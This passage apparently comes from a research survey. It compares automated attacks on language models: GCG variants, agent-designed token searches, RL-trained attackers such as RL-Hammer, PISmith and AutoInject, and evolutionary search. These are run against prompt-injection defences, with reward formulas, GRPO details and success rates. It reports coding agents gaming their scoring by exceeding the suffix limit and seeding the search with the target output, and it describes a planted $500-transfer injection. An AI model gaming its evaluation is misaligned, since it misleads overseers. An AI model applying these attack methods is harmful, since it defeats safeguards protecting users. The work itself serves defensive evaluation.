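| GCG, default settings | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| I-GCG, tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| Agent's algorithm (version 82) | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

The agent's algorithm has the best average and is far ahead on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. On Llama 2, however, it does worse than GCG with default settings, even though the agent had worked with that model.

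The researchers then used the algorithms from this second experiment for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text. They planted an instruction and a twenty-token suffix in a document to make the model print one fixed word instead of doing the user's task. The best agent-written algorithms succeeded in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best tuned published algorithm. The agent had not used this model or any prompt injection task while developing the algorithms. The algorithms carried over to the new target, but each suffix still required a new search with access to the target's weights.

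Many of the suffixes that worked on Meta-SecAlign contain readable fragments that resemble injections written by people, while those for the safeguard model are mostly unreadable. The searches chose tokens directly, and some suffixes may not split back into the same tokens after being converted to text. An attacker who can only submit text might therefore not be able to reproduce every success.

These figures match the revised abstract of *Claudini* for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. An earlier abstract reported 40% for the agent's algorithms and at most 10% for existing methods on the safeguard model, and 100% and 56% on Meta-SecAlign. The agent's algorithms lead in both versions, but their lead on Meta-SecAlign shrank from 44 percentage points to 18, so the size of the lead is less certain than which methods are ahead.

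### What the agents changed, and how they cheated

Most of the progress came from combining published ideas and adjusting their settings. When Opus 4.6 started with only GCG and internet access, its best training loss on Qwen2.5 was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. The new ideas were mostly ways to get a stalled search moving again. The researchers suspect their set-up limited invention, because the agents could learn only from complete attack runs and could not investigate smaller questions along the way.

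Opus 4.6 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 independently developed the same algorithm for the random-token task. The algorithm builds on ADC, a 2024 method that starts with a blend of many tokens at each position and gradually narrows each blend to a single token. ADC uses a continuous approximation, as do GBDA and PEZ, which failed completely in the 2023 experiment with exact sentences.

The agents also exploited the scoring. In one run, around the 95th version of its algorithm, Claude began lengthening the suffix beyond the limit, trying many random starting points, and starting each search from the previous best suffix. These tricks greatly reduced the training loss but did not help on held-out requests. GPT-5.5 used the fact that the 10-token target output fit within the 15-token input, and started its search from an input containing that output. Its test loss of 0.04 was the lowest of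 any agent on Qwen2.5, but on Meta-SecAlign the resulting algorithm did worse than the tuned published methods.

### Judging a family of methods by one algorithm

GCG is often the only token-gradient method in a comparison, so readers can mistake its results for the best that token-gradient search can do. In the random-token results, automatic tuning cut GCG's average loss by about a quarter, and the best agent-written algorithm had less than half the loss of default GCG. *Claudini* therefore urges anyone proposing a new attack to compare it with tuned baselines or to give their own method the same tuning.

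A trained attacker that beats GCG at its default settings has beaten one configuration of a 2023 algorithm. A claim about token-gradient search as a whole would require testing against a recent, tuned optimiser with similar compute. The same applies when GCG fails against a defence, so its 5.9% success rate on HarmBench's hardened model is best read as a lower bound on what token-gradient search could achieve there.

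*Claudini*'s own ranking is similarly limited. To test optimisers alone, the researchers removed features designed for jailbreaking, such as judges that score replies, so a method that depends on those features can rank low without being a weak attack. The agents also worked only on token-search algorithms. Trained attackers might have improved as much or more if the agents had worked on them too.

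## How does reinforcement learning train a language model to attack?

Reinforcement learning makes the attacker more likely to write prompts like those that have worked. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) compared it with simpler methods of making a DeepMind chatbot give offensive replies. The target was Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, given a written introduction before each conversation so that it would behave as a chatbot. The attacker was another copy of Gopher. The judge was a 1.4-billion-parameter version that the researchers trained on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots. It estimated the probability that a reply was offensive, and a probability of 0.5 or more counted as a failure.

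### Four ways to build an attacker from one model

The first attacker had no extra training. The researchers gave it the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, let it continue the list, and collected half a million different questions. Of these, 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies.

A few-shot attacker, which learns from examples in its prompt, reused those results without any change to its weights. Before the attacker wrote each new question, the researchers added five earlier ones to the list, favouring those that had received offensive replies. If the judge gave a reply probability $r$ of being offensive, the question had a sampling weight of $e^{10r}$, so a question with $r = 0.9$ was about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one with $r = 0.1$. This attacker's questions received offensive replies 7.7% of the time.

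The researchers made the supervised attacker by training the model for one pass on the questions that had drawn offensive replies, so that it would write more like them. Its questions drew offensive replies 8.7% of the time.

The researchers then trained the supervised attacker further with reinforcement learning. The reward for a question was $-\log(1-r)$, which is 0.7 when $r$ is 0.5, 2.3 when $r$ is 0.9 and 4.6 when $r$ is 0.99. The attacker could therefore get a small reward even when the judge found a reply only slightly suspicious. An output without a question mark received a reward of −3. The researchers also added a KL penalty, which grows as the attacker's output distribution moves away from the supervised model's, and trained three versions with different penalty weights.

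| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 3.7% | 70.5% |
| Few-shot attacker | 7.7% | 66.8% |
| Supervised attacker | 8.7% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty weight 0.4 | 13.9% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty weight 0.35 | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty weight 0.3 | 42.3% | 23.3% |
| People paid to provoke chatbots | 11.7% | 69.1% |

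The strongest version of the attacker made the chatbot fail more than eleven times as often as the untrained attacker did, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", and most asked some version of what someone would do if they were invisible. With the heaviest penalty, the attacker's questions were about as effective and as varied as those written by people.

A smaller Gopher attacker, with seven billion parameters, also reached that level without reinforcement learning. It scored 13.4% when the researchers chose its few-shot examples almost entirely from the highest-scoring questions, and 79.1% of its three-word sequences were unique. However, 36.1% of its questions were themselves offensive, compared with 13.5% for the most heavily penalised trained attacker. All these rates are approximate because the judge matched human labels on only 84.5% of its test examples.

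### The objective

Let $q_\theta(x \mid g)$ be the probability that an attacker with weights $\theta$ writes the prompt $x$ when its goal is $g$. Let $q_0$ be the model it started as, and $r(x,g)$ the reward that the judge assigns after the target has replied. Training tries to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{g}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q_\theta(\cdot \mid g)}\big[r(x,g)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\theta(\cdot \mid g)\,\|\,q_0(\cdot \mid g)\big)\Big]$$

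The first term is the average reward. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, it equals the success rate per attempt. The second term is the KL penalty, where the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_\theta \,\|\, q_0) = \sum_x q_\theta(x \mid g) \log \frac{q_\theta(x \mid g)}{q_0(x \mid g)}$$

The penalty is zero when the attacker writes exactly as it did at the start, and it grows as the attacker concentrates on prompts it was originally unlikely to write. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight relative to the reward. Perez and colleagues weighted the penalty by $\alpha$ and the reward by $1-\alpha$, so their $\beta$ is effectively $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, which is 0.67 for their heaviest penalty and 0.43 for their lightest.

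For any $\beta$ above zero, a short calculation gives the best possible attacker:

$$q^*(x \mid g) \propto q_0(x \mid g)\, e^{r(x,g)/\beta}$$

Suppose 1% of the starting model's prompts succeed and the reward is 0 or 1. With $\beta = 1$, each successful prompt becomes 2.7 times as likely relative to the failures, and the success rate rises only to 2.7%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000 and the success rate is 99.6%. A weak penalty allows a nearly perfect success rate in principle, but training can move towards it only if the model samples prompts that succeed.

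Researchers disagree about whether an attacker needs the penalty. Perez and colleagues included it to stop the attacker from collapsing onto one high-reward question. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, removed it from their method, RL-Hammer, because they wanted the highest success rate and did not need to preserve the attacker's other abilities. Even a $\beta$ of 0.01 noticeably lowered their attacker's rewards. The attacker's prompts stayed readable without the penalty, which they attribute to starting from a language model that already wrote fluent text.

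To increase the average reward, the training algorithm uses the identity

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q_\theta}\big[r(x,g)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q_\theta}\big[r(x,g)\, \nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(x \mid g)\big]$$

The target and judge enter only through the number $r(x,g)$, which is why text-only access to the target is enough.

### One GRPO update

The identity works with raw rewards, but learning is steadier if each reward is compared with the attacker's usual reward. Perez and colleagues trained an extra part of the network to predict the reward. Wen and colleagues thought such a predictor was unstable and needed a lot of computation to train, so they used GRPO, which compares each reward with the group's average instead.

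In one update, the attacker writes $K$ prompts for a goal, the target replies to each, and the judge gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$. GRPO converts each reward into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The algorithm then changes the attacker's weights to reduce the loss

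$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\epsilon_c,\, 1+\epsilon_c)\, A_i\big) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_\theta \,\|\, q_0)$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the prompt's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it, so it starts at 1. If $\epsilon_c$ is 0.2, the loss stops pushing up a successful prompt's probability once the prompt is 20% more likely, and stops pushing down a failed prompt's probability once the prompt is 20% less likely. This keeps one small batch from changing the attacker too much. The attacker then writes new prompts with its updated weights, and the cycle repeats.

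Suppose one prompt in a group of 16 succeeds. The average reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is 0.242. The successful prompt's advantage is $(1-0.0625)/0.242 \approx +3.87$, and each failed prompt's is $(0-0.0625)/0.242 \approx -0.26$. The 15 negative advantages add up to −3.87, which balances the positive one. The update makes the successful prompt more likely and each failed prompt slightly less likely. If eight of the 16 had succeeded, each successful prompt's advantage would have been +1 and each failed prompt's −1.

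Many implementations compute the ratio for each token but give every token in a prompt the same advantage, so a word that did not contribute to a prompt's success gets as much credit as the words that caused it. Over many groups, such words tend to appear in failures too, and their credit cancels out. If successes are very rare, there may be too few groups for this to happen.

*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper about training agents to resist prompt injection, gives an example of what these updates can produce. A user asks an agent to open a recipe page that contains a planted request to send \$500 to a stranger. Llama 3.1 8B ignored the planted request as first written. The paper reports that after 20 training epochs, or passes through the training goals, an RL-Hammer attacker produced a version that worked by surrounding the request with claims that everything necessary was already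 authorised and available. In this case, the same training didn't produce a successful attack against the model hardened in the paper.

### When every attempt fails

When a whole group fails, the formula gives every prompt an advantage of zero, which is the cold-start problem. The same happens if the whole group succeeds. *Climbing the Hill* calls a group informative if it contains at least one success and one failure. When each prompt for a goal succeeds with probability $s$, the chance of an informative group is

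$$1 - (1-s)^K - s^K$$

At a 1% success rate, about 85% of groups of 16 prompts contain no success ($0.99^{16} \approx 0.85$), and the attacker learns nothing from them. Published methods use different group sizes. Wen and colleagues describe eight prompts per goal in their paper, but *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, reports that their released settings use 32. The table gives the share of groups in which every prompt fails.

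| Success rate per prompt | Group of 8 | Group of 16 | Group of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 3% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 72% |
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 96.8% |

Larger groups are less likely to fail completely, but they use more target queries. At a success rate of 0.1%, a group of 32 still fails completely almost as often as a group of eight. Success rates also vary between goals. If an attacker always succeeds on one goal in a hundred and never on the others, its average success rate is 1%, but none of its groups are informative.

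Training can also stall when only one attack in a group succeeds. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker with standard GRPO against an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, and the reward stayed near zero. The attacker copied the few prompts that had happened to work, and its outputs became so alike that it stopped finding new attacks.

They made two changes to GRPO. The first adds a bonus for varied output that applies only when variety falls below a set level, because a constant bonus would dominate while rewards were scarce and the prompts would degenerate into incoherent text. The second multiplies the advantage of successful prompts by up to about five when successes are rare. If the multiplier starts below a 50% success rate, the single success in the group of 16 would get an advantage of about 17 instead of 3.87.

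Both changes work only if some of the attacker's attempts succeed. *Climbing the Hill* reports that PISmith, starting from a small open model, never succeeded when trained directly against OpenAI's recent models GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra.

### Giving credit for a near miss

One remedy is to replace the pass-or-fail reward with a graded one, so that failed prompts in the same group receive different rewards. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) does this by comparing attempts. Its method, AutoInject, trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write short suffixes that follow a fixed injection template. A separate language model, usually GPT-4o mini, is given the goal, each new suffix and the best suffix so far. It reasons about which suffix is more likely to work, then outputs 1 if the new one is better and 0 if it isn't.

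AutoInject uses the probability that this judge gives to the answer 1, which it reads from the judge's output scores. Two suffixes that both fail might receive 0.7 and 0.4, and the attacker then learns to write more like the first. The full reward is

$$R = 0.7\, r_{\text{attack}} + 0.3\, r_{\text{user}} + \gamma\, r_{\text{compare}}$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}$ records whether the agent carried out the injected goal and $r_{\text{user}}$ whether it also completed the user's task. The weight $\gamma$ is 0.8 during the first tenth of the query budget and falls in steps to 0.1 in the second half, by which time the attacker may have real successes to learn from.

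The comparison helped most on the harder target, GPT-5 nano, where removing it lowered the success rate on a set of banking tasks from 36.6% to 25.0%. On GPT-4.1 nano, the rate fell only from 97.7% to 95.1%. However, the comparison is only another model's prediction of what will work. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so if every prompt fails, tiny differences between these predictions can produce advantages as large as those from real successes. The attacker may therefore learn the judge's preferences for many updates instead of the target's weaknesses.

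Perez and colleagues used a simpler form of partial credit, a reward that rose with the judge's probability that a reply was offensive. *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a Microsoft paper, has GPT-4.1 score how well the target's reply matches the goal, how harmful it is and how detailed it is. GPT-4.1 also scores the attacker's prompt for coherence and for staying on the goal, so the attacker gets some feedback even when the target refuses everything. The attacker sometimes answered the harmful request itself instead of writing an attack, so the researchers added a check that sets the prompt's score to zero when it looks like an answer.

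If the attacker can see the target's token probabilities, it could also get partial credit for making a wanted output more likely, as GCG does when it raises the probability that the reply opens with "Sure". Chen and colleagues explain that this works less well for prompt injection, because an injection succeeds only if the agent calls the right tool with the right details, and an agent that is more willing to comply won't necessarily do that.

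### Learning on an easier target

RL-Hammer keeps the pass-or-fail test and adds a second target that is easier to break. Each prompt goes to both models and earns 1 if it breaks both, $\alpha$ if it breaks only the robust one, $1-\alpha$ if it breaks only the easy one, and 0 if it breaks neither. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and, in a group of 16, one prompt breaks both targets and three break only the easy one. The advantages are about +2.9 for the first prompt, +1.2 for each of the three, and −0.5 for the others. If no prompt had broken the robust target, the attacker would still have learned something from the three that broke the easy one.

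Wen and colleagues found that training first on the easy target and then on the robust one didn't work, because the attacker had overfitted to the easy target. Midway through training on the easy target, however, some of the attacker's prompts also worked on the robust one. Training on both from the start let the attacker build on those prompts and raised its success rate on GPT-4o from 0% to 98%.

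The researchers also had to control the form of the attacker's output. Without a rule, the attacker began to write very long, repetitive prompts and sometimes gibberish, so the researchers gave a reward only if the attack worked and the prompt was between two required markers. When they tried a separate reward for using the markers, the attacker learned to use them and neglected the attack.

An easier target helps only if some attacks carry over from it to the robust one. *Climbing the Hill* reports that RL-Hammer, with Llama 3.1 8B as the easy target, had no success against GPT-5.6 Luna or Terra. *Heads of Security* (2026), a paper on defending models against prompt injection, describes an attacker trained against Luna with a different easy target, the open-weight GPT-OSS-20B set to a low reasoning effort. The paper cautions that some of its comparisons between attackers mix the effect of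 the easy target with that of the training setting. A defence tested against one RL-Hammer attacker may face a much stronger one trained with a better easy target.

*Climbing the Hill* trains an attacker on a series of targets instead of two at once. After each stage, the researchers freeze the attacker, test it on candidates for the next stage, and choose the most robust one it can sometimes break. An attacker trained on GPT-5 nano and then on GPT-5.6 Luna broke Luna within ten attempts in 87.5% of test cases, compared with 1.4% when the first stage was GPT-4o mini. Moving directly from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5.6 Terra gave 1.6% on Terra, but adding Luna in between gave 45.0%.

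These results help explain why Wen and colleagues failed when they trained on an easy target first. The step from a small open model to GPT-4o was probably so large that the attacker had no successes to learn from. Fixing this requires a suitable intermediate target, and the algorithm in *Climbing the Hill* stops if the attacker can't succeed even once against any of the available models.

### Training for one goal or for many

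AutoInject trains a new attacker for each pair of user task and injected goal. Training uses at most 260 queries, in about 32 groups of eight, and stops early if a suffix achieves the injected goal while the agent also completes the user's task. The useful result is the suffix, so the method resembles direct search even though it changes the attacker's weights. Chen and colleagues also tested some of the suffixes on other tasks and models.

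RL-Hammer trains one attacker on 310 goals from InjecAgent, a benchmark of injections planted in the outputs of an agent's tools, and tests it on 100 others. Training generates eight prompts per goal in each of 40 epochs, about 99,000 in total, and sends each prompt to both targets. Yin and colleagues train on only 100 examples from one question-answering dataset and test on 13 datasets, some with much longer documents.

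Perez and colleagues' attacker, which fits neither description exactly, received the same short prompt every time and no particular goal, and any offensive reply counted as a success. It could therefore meet its whole objective with a single theme that worked.

When rewards are sparse, an attacker trained on one goal learns nothing until a prompt succeeds, unless it gets partial credit. An attacker trained on many goals can apply what it learns from the easier ones to the harder ones, just as RL-Hammer carries attacks from an easy target to a robust one. But training on many goals also favours wording that works on many of them, so the attacker may miss an attack that only one goal requires.

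## Which method finds more failures on the same target?

When the target is hard and every method uses the same small language model, training the attacker's weights finds more failures than sampling or text search. The best evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who switched off parts of AutoInject one at a time. Most other comparisons change the attacker model, the budget and the attacker's access at once, so it is hard to tell which change caused the difference in results.

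Chen and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools to handle a user's banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. Each test pairs a user task with an injected task, which the attacker plants in data the agent reads, such as an email. A program checks whether the agent carried out each task. The benchmark has 949 pairs, 144 of them in the banking section.

### The same small model with and without training

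The table gives attack success rates on the banking pairs. Each method had a budget of 260 queries per pair. Every method except the random-change one used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write the attacks.

| Method | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling from the untrained model | 90.5% | 17.4% |
| Untrained model, with a judge's comparisons and the best suffix so far | 88.3% | 19.4% |
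| GRPO without the comparisons | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| GRPO with the comparisons (AutoInject) | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| Random changes to the best suffix so far | – | 16.0% |
| Evolutionary search | – | 13.9% |

Sampling already broke nine in ten pairs on GPT-4.1 nano, so training could add little. On GPT-5 nano, full AutoInject's success rate was twice that of sampling. The comparisons helped much more when the attacker was also being trained, adding 12 points to GRPO but only two to the untrained model.

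The gain from GRPO without comparisons is less certain, because its 95% confidence interval (19% to 33%) overlaps with the one for sampling (12% to 24%), while the interval for full AutoInject (29% to 45%) does not. AutoInject's exact figure, 36.57%, doesn't match any whole number of pairs out of 144, but it does match 49 out of 134, which suggests that ten pairs were dropped. If the attack failed on all ten, the rate would be 34%.

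The evolutionary search was a weakened version of Nasr and colleagues' method. To match AutoInject's conditions, Chen and colleagues cut the number of queries from 800 to 260, had the 1.5-billion-parameter model write the attacks instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and hid the target's output. This version did slightly worse than sampling with no feedback. A model that small may be unable to learn much from a list of past attempts in its prompt, whereas gradient updates can still improve it.

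The random-change method alters 30% of the best suffix's tokens at each step and uses the same reward as AutoInject. Across the full benchmark, AutoInject beat it on all five targets, including Gemini 2.5 Flash (58.0% to 34.0%), GPT-5 nano (11.5% to 4.8%) and GPT-4.1 nano (48.0% to 45.0%). AutoInject also beat it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 12.6% to 7.6%, but only on the banking pairs. Most of these targets are small, cheap models from 2024 and 2025.

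AgentDojo's fixed templates did much worse, with the best reaching 23.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.6% on GPT-5 nano. However, a template gets one attempt at each pair, while AutoInject can try up to 260 suffixes and stop when one works.

### AutoInject against GCG and tree search

Chen and colleagues also compared AutoInject with other published attacks on two open models with four billion parameters each. They used 80 pairs, 20 from each section of AgentDojo.

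| Attack | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Injected task stated directly | 11.2% | 6.7% |
| Random text added before and after | 9.7% | 5.9% |
| GCG | 23.0% | 20.2% |
| TAP | 36.6% | – |
| Random changes to the best suffix so far | 30.0% | 26.25% |
| Evolutionary search | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| AutoInject | 42.5% | 35.0% |

AutoInject and evolutionary search performed about equally, with 34 and 32 successes on Qwen3 and 28 each on Gemma 3. Chen and colleagues had also tuned AutoInject's training settings for these two targets but left evolutionary search at its defaults.

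The GCG and TAP figures come from David Hofer's master's thesis at ETH Zurich, so Chen and colleagues did not run these attacks alongside their own. Their paper describes the budgets of all the optimisation attacks as equivalent to AutoInject's. But AutoInject makes 260 evaluations and a standard GCG run makes about a thousand times as many, so either GCG had a tiny fraction of its usual budget or the thesis counted queries differently. The GCG and TAP percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers out of 80, which suggests a different way of averaging.

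GCG would have been at a disadvantage even with a full budget, because a target that begins its reply with "Sure" may still call the wrong tool. The table is therefore weak evidence about token-gradient search. The recent optimisers in *Claudini* would be a fairer comparison.

### Attackers that train on other tasks

AutoInject restarts training for every test pair, whereas PISmith trains once and then attacks cases it has not seen. Yin and colleagues tested PISmith on the eight-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign. The attacks were meant to make the model add a phishing link to its answer, for example, or falsely tell the user that their account was suspended.

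PISmith's attacker is a four-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 100 question-answering examples. Training made ten passes over the examples, with 15 prompts per example in each pass, and took about 15,000 queries. Yin and colleagues then tested the attacker on 13 datasets and compared it with searches that used the same Qwen model but started from scratch on each case. One search, PAIR, ran ten parallel conversations of up to five rounds each. Another, Strategy, rewrites the injection using a library of tactics, such as claiming authority. The table gives average success rates over the 13 datasets.

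| Attack | One attempt | Within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Injected task stated directly | 4% | – |
| Combination of handwritten tricks | 7% | – |
| TAP | 11% | – |
| PAIR | 16% | – |
| Strategy | 21% | – |
| Standard GRPO | 5% | 13% |
| RL-Hammer | 48% | 70% |
| PISmith | 87% | 100% |

For the search methods, "one attempt" means the result of a whole search on that case. PISmith's 87% is the success rate of a single prompt, written without any further queries to the target.

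Three of the methods in this table use reinforcement learning, and their success rates range from 5% to 87%. Standard GRPO did worse than every search method. It used the same attacker model and training examples as PISmith, but lacked PISmith's bonus for varied output and its extra weight on rare successes. Without the bonus, PISmith's rate fell to 9%, and without the extra weight it fell to 57%. Reinforcement learning can therefore do better or worse than search, depending on whether the attacker gets past the early stage of training, when it has few successes to learn from.

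RL-Hammer did worst on a set of long documents where the user asks for only the answer, succeeding 1% of the time compared with 61% for PISmith. The two were close on InjecAgent, the benchmark that RL-Hammer's developers used. Against the same Meta-SecAlign model, RL-Hammer succeeded on 98% of single attempts and PISmith on 99%, while no search method exceeded 4%. Against GPT-5 nano, the figures were 86% and 95%, and the best search method reached 18%.

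Yin and colleagues also ran PISmith on AgentDojo, so it can be roughly compared with AutoInject. The two papers' figures for AgentDojo's six templates match to the nearest percentage point on all three shared targets, so their test conditions were probably similar.

| Target | AutoInject, up to 260 queries per pair | PISmith, one attempt | PISmith, within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 50.4% | 62% | 78% |
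| GPT-4.1 nano | 48.0% | 64% | 81% |
| GPT-5 nano | 11.5% | 24% | 38% |

PISmith's lead partly reflects its larger attacker model. The attacker also trained on half of the injected tasks in AgentDojo's workspace section, which is part of the full benchmark used for testing, so some test pairs probably overlapped with its training data. Adding software-development tasks from another benchmark to the training raised the single-attempt success rate on GPT-5 nano from 24% to 52%.

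### RL-Hammer in two sets of hands

Chen and colleagues got much worse results from RL-Hammer than Yin and colleagues did. They trained it against GPT-5 nano on 114 banking pairs with 3,900 queries, then tested it on eight pairs from all four sections of AgentDojo. For comparison, they reused unchanged suffixes that AutoInject had found on five banking pairs.

The reused suffixes succeeded more often than RL-Hammer on four of the five targets. Their success rate was 48.3% on GPT-4o mini, compared with 25.0% for RL-Hammer, and 55.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where RL-Hammer never succeeded. RL-Hammer did better on GPT-5 nano, at 25.0% compared with 10.0%, but all its successes there were on the two banking pairs among the eight.

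Chen and colleagues say they followed RL-Hammer's original procedure, but the published method generates about 99,000 prompts in training, roughly 25 times their budget. They also chose AutoInject's five source pairs because it had succeeded most often on them. The result shows that a few good suffixes can beat an attacker with little training, but not how AutoInject compares with RL-Hammer trained on the full number of prompts.

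All of these targets are also much easier than GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, where RL-Hammer and PISmith both failed completely in *Climbing the Hill*.

### Twelve defences and mostly one automated attack each

Nasr and colleagues set out to break twelve defences, not to compare attack methods. For each defence, they picked the attack they thought most likely to work, using evolutionary search on eight and reinforcement learning on the other four.

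RPO is the only defence for which the paper reports two automated methods, and the only one it attacks using gradients. The success rates were 98% for reinforcement learning and 96% for GCG. Both are so close to the maximum that the defence was too weak to show which method is better.

Reinforcement learning was not compared with another method on the other three defences. It succeeded on every HarmBench request against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, and in every case against StruQ, which trains a model to separate instructions from data. The remaining defence, Data Sentinel, required a more complicated attack.

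The attacker in these experiments was a closed-source model without safety training. The researchers gave it the part of each defence's paper that explains how the defence works. In each session, the attacker wrote a prompt, saw the target's reply and a score, reflected on them and tried again, for five rounds. The best of the five scores was the session's result. The researchers ran 32 sessions (160 attempts) per example and used GRPO to update the attacker's weights across sessions.

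This attacker therefore combined guided search with weight updates, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also had more information than an attacker that receives only the target's text. The scores were based on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a piece of text is under a model, so they improved as the wanted reply became more likely, even before that reply appeared. GCG gets the same kind of graded signal from its loss.

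Data Sentinel tests whether a document contains an injection by giving a detector model a secret key and asking it to repeat the key while ignoring the document. If the detector fails to repeat the key, it has presumably followed instructions in the document instead. An attacker must get past this test and also make the target do a different task from the one it was assigned. Nasr and colleagues assigned the target either spam detection or judging whether a text is positive or negative, and had the attacker try to make it do the other.

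The attacker's score stayed low at first because the detector caught its simple prompts. Midway through training, the attacker found a few prompts that partly worked, refined them quickly and settled on one that exploited details of the defence. This prompt described the target's job as detecting spam, with sentiment as a secondary clue, so the new task looked like a version of the old one. The attacker eventually got the target to do the wrong task with over 80% accuracy in both directions, about as well as with no defence.

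On the other defences, the score rose gradually. The jump on Data Sentinel shows that a comparison can depend heavily on when training stops. If the training budget had run out before the jump, Nasr and colleagues would have recorded that the defence withstood the attack.

### What human attackers found

Nasr and colleagues compared their evolutionary search with human attackers by running a competition with more than 500 participants and \$20,000 in prizes. Competitors wrote injections for AgentDojo tasks and could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. The competition and the search shared 29 scenarios, each combining a model, a defence and a pair of tasks.

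The search succeeded on 20 of the 29 scenarios (69%) within 800 queries. At least one competitor succeeded on every scenario, so the nine that the search missed did have failures to find. A comparison between automated attacks usually can't establish that.

The comparison favored the people, however. Up to several hundred of them tried each scenario, and one person's success counted for the whole group. The search had a single run, without the independent restarts that Nasr and colleagues expect to help. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

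In many cases, the model also mattered more than the defence protecting it. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search succeeded on 71% to 99% of test cases across seven defences. With GPT-5 mini, it succeeded on 75% with no defence and on 47% to 81% with each of those defences.

### Three searches and three trained attackers on the same cases

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing all the recent text-based attacks in one study. They tested TAP, Strategy, a genetic search modelled on that of Nasr and colleagues, AutoInject, RL-Hammer and PISmith. The targets were Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with no defence, with seven existing defences, and with the researchers' own defence, RETA, which trains the target to check that its next action follows from the user's request.

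They used 40 AgentDojo cases per target and mostly report the average over all six attacks.

| Defence | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| PIGuard (a filter) | 33.8% | 18.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 12.5% | 5.0% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 3.75% |

The averages don't show which attack did best, but some separate results are available for genetic search. On undefended Qwen3, it succeeded in 23 of 40 cases (57.5%). All six attacks together had 77 successes in 240 attempts, so the other five must have averaged 27%. Against RETA, genetic search was the most successful attack on both targets, but it had only three successes on Qwen3 and two on Llama. The other five attacks had seven successes on Llama in total, so at least two of them must have tied with it.

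These results provide no evidence that trained attackers generally beat search. Genetic search did about twice as well as the average of the other methods on the undefended model, although that average includes TAP and Strategy as well as the three trained attackers. With only 40 cases, one or two successes can change the ranking.

The attacks were probably not at full strength, either. He and colleagues picked cases in which the undefended model was already vulnerable, yet on Qwen3 the optimised attacks failed on two-thirds of them. Five fixed templates succeeded an average of 33.3% of the time on a broader set of 420 cases, slightly more often than the optimised attacks did on the easier ones. The optimised attacks did find weaknesses that the templates missed. On Qwen3, the best optimised attack against each defence succeeded 41.8% of the time on average, compared with 21.7% for the best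 template.

### Three results on Meta-SecAlign-70B

The largest apparent gap between methods is on the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, where published success rates range from 22% to 100%.

| | AutoInject | Evolutionary search | Agent-designed token search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Chen and colleagues | Nasr and colleagues | *Claudini* |
| Success rate | 21.88% | 96% | 100% |
| Test cases | 32 | 80 | 50 |
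| Injected task | Hardest AgentDojo tasks | AgentDojo tasks, without banking | Print one fixed word |
| What the attacker could use | Whether each task succeeded | The target's full output | The target's weights and gradients |
| What wrote the attack | A trained 1.5-billion-parameter model | Gemini 2.5 Pro, without training | A search algorithm written by coding agents |
| Budget per case | 260 queries | 800 queries | A new gradient search |

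AutoInject succeeded in seven of 32 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 39%, so chance can't explain the gap. Part of the gap comes from the test cases. Chen and colleagues chose the two user tasks and four injected tasks they considered hardest in each section. *Claudini*'s task was much simpler because the target only had to print a word, whereas an AgentDojo attack must make the agent call the right tool with the right details.

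*Claudini* also had far more access to its target than the other two, and its attacks require the model's weights. Even the best tuned published algorithm in that experiment reached 82%, which suggests that gradients make this task fairly easy.

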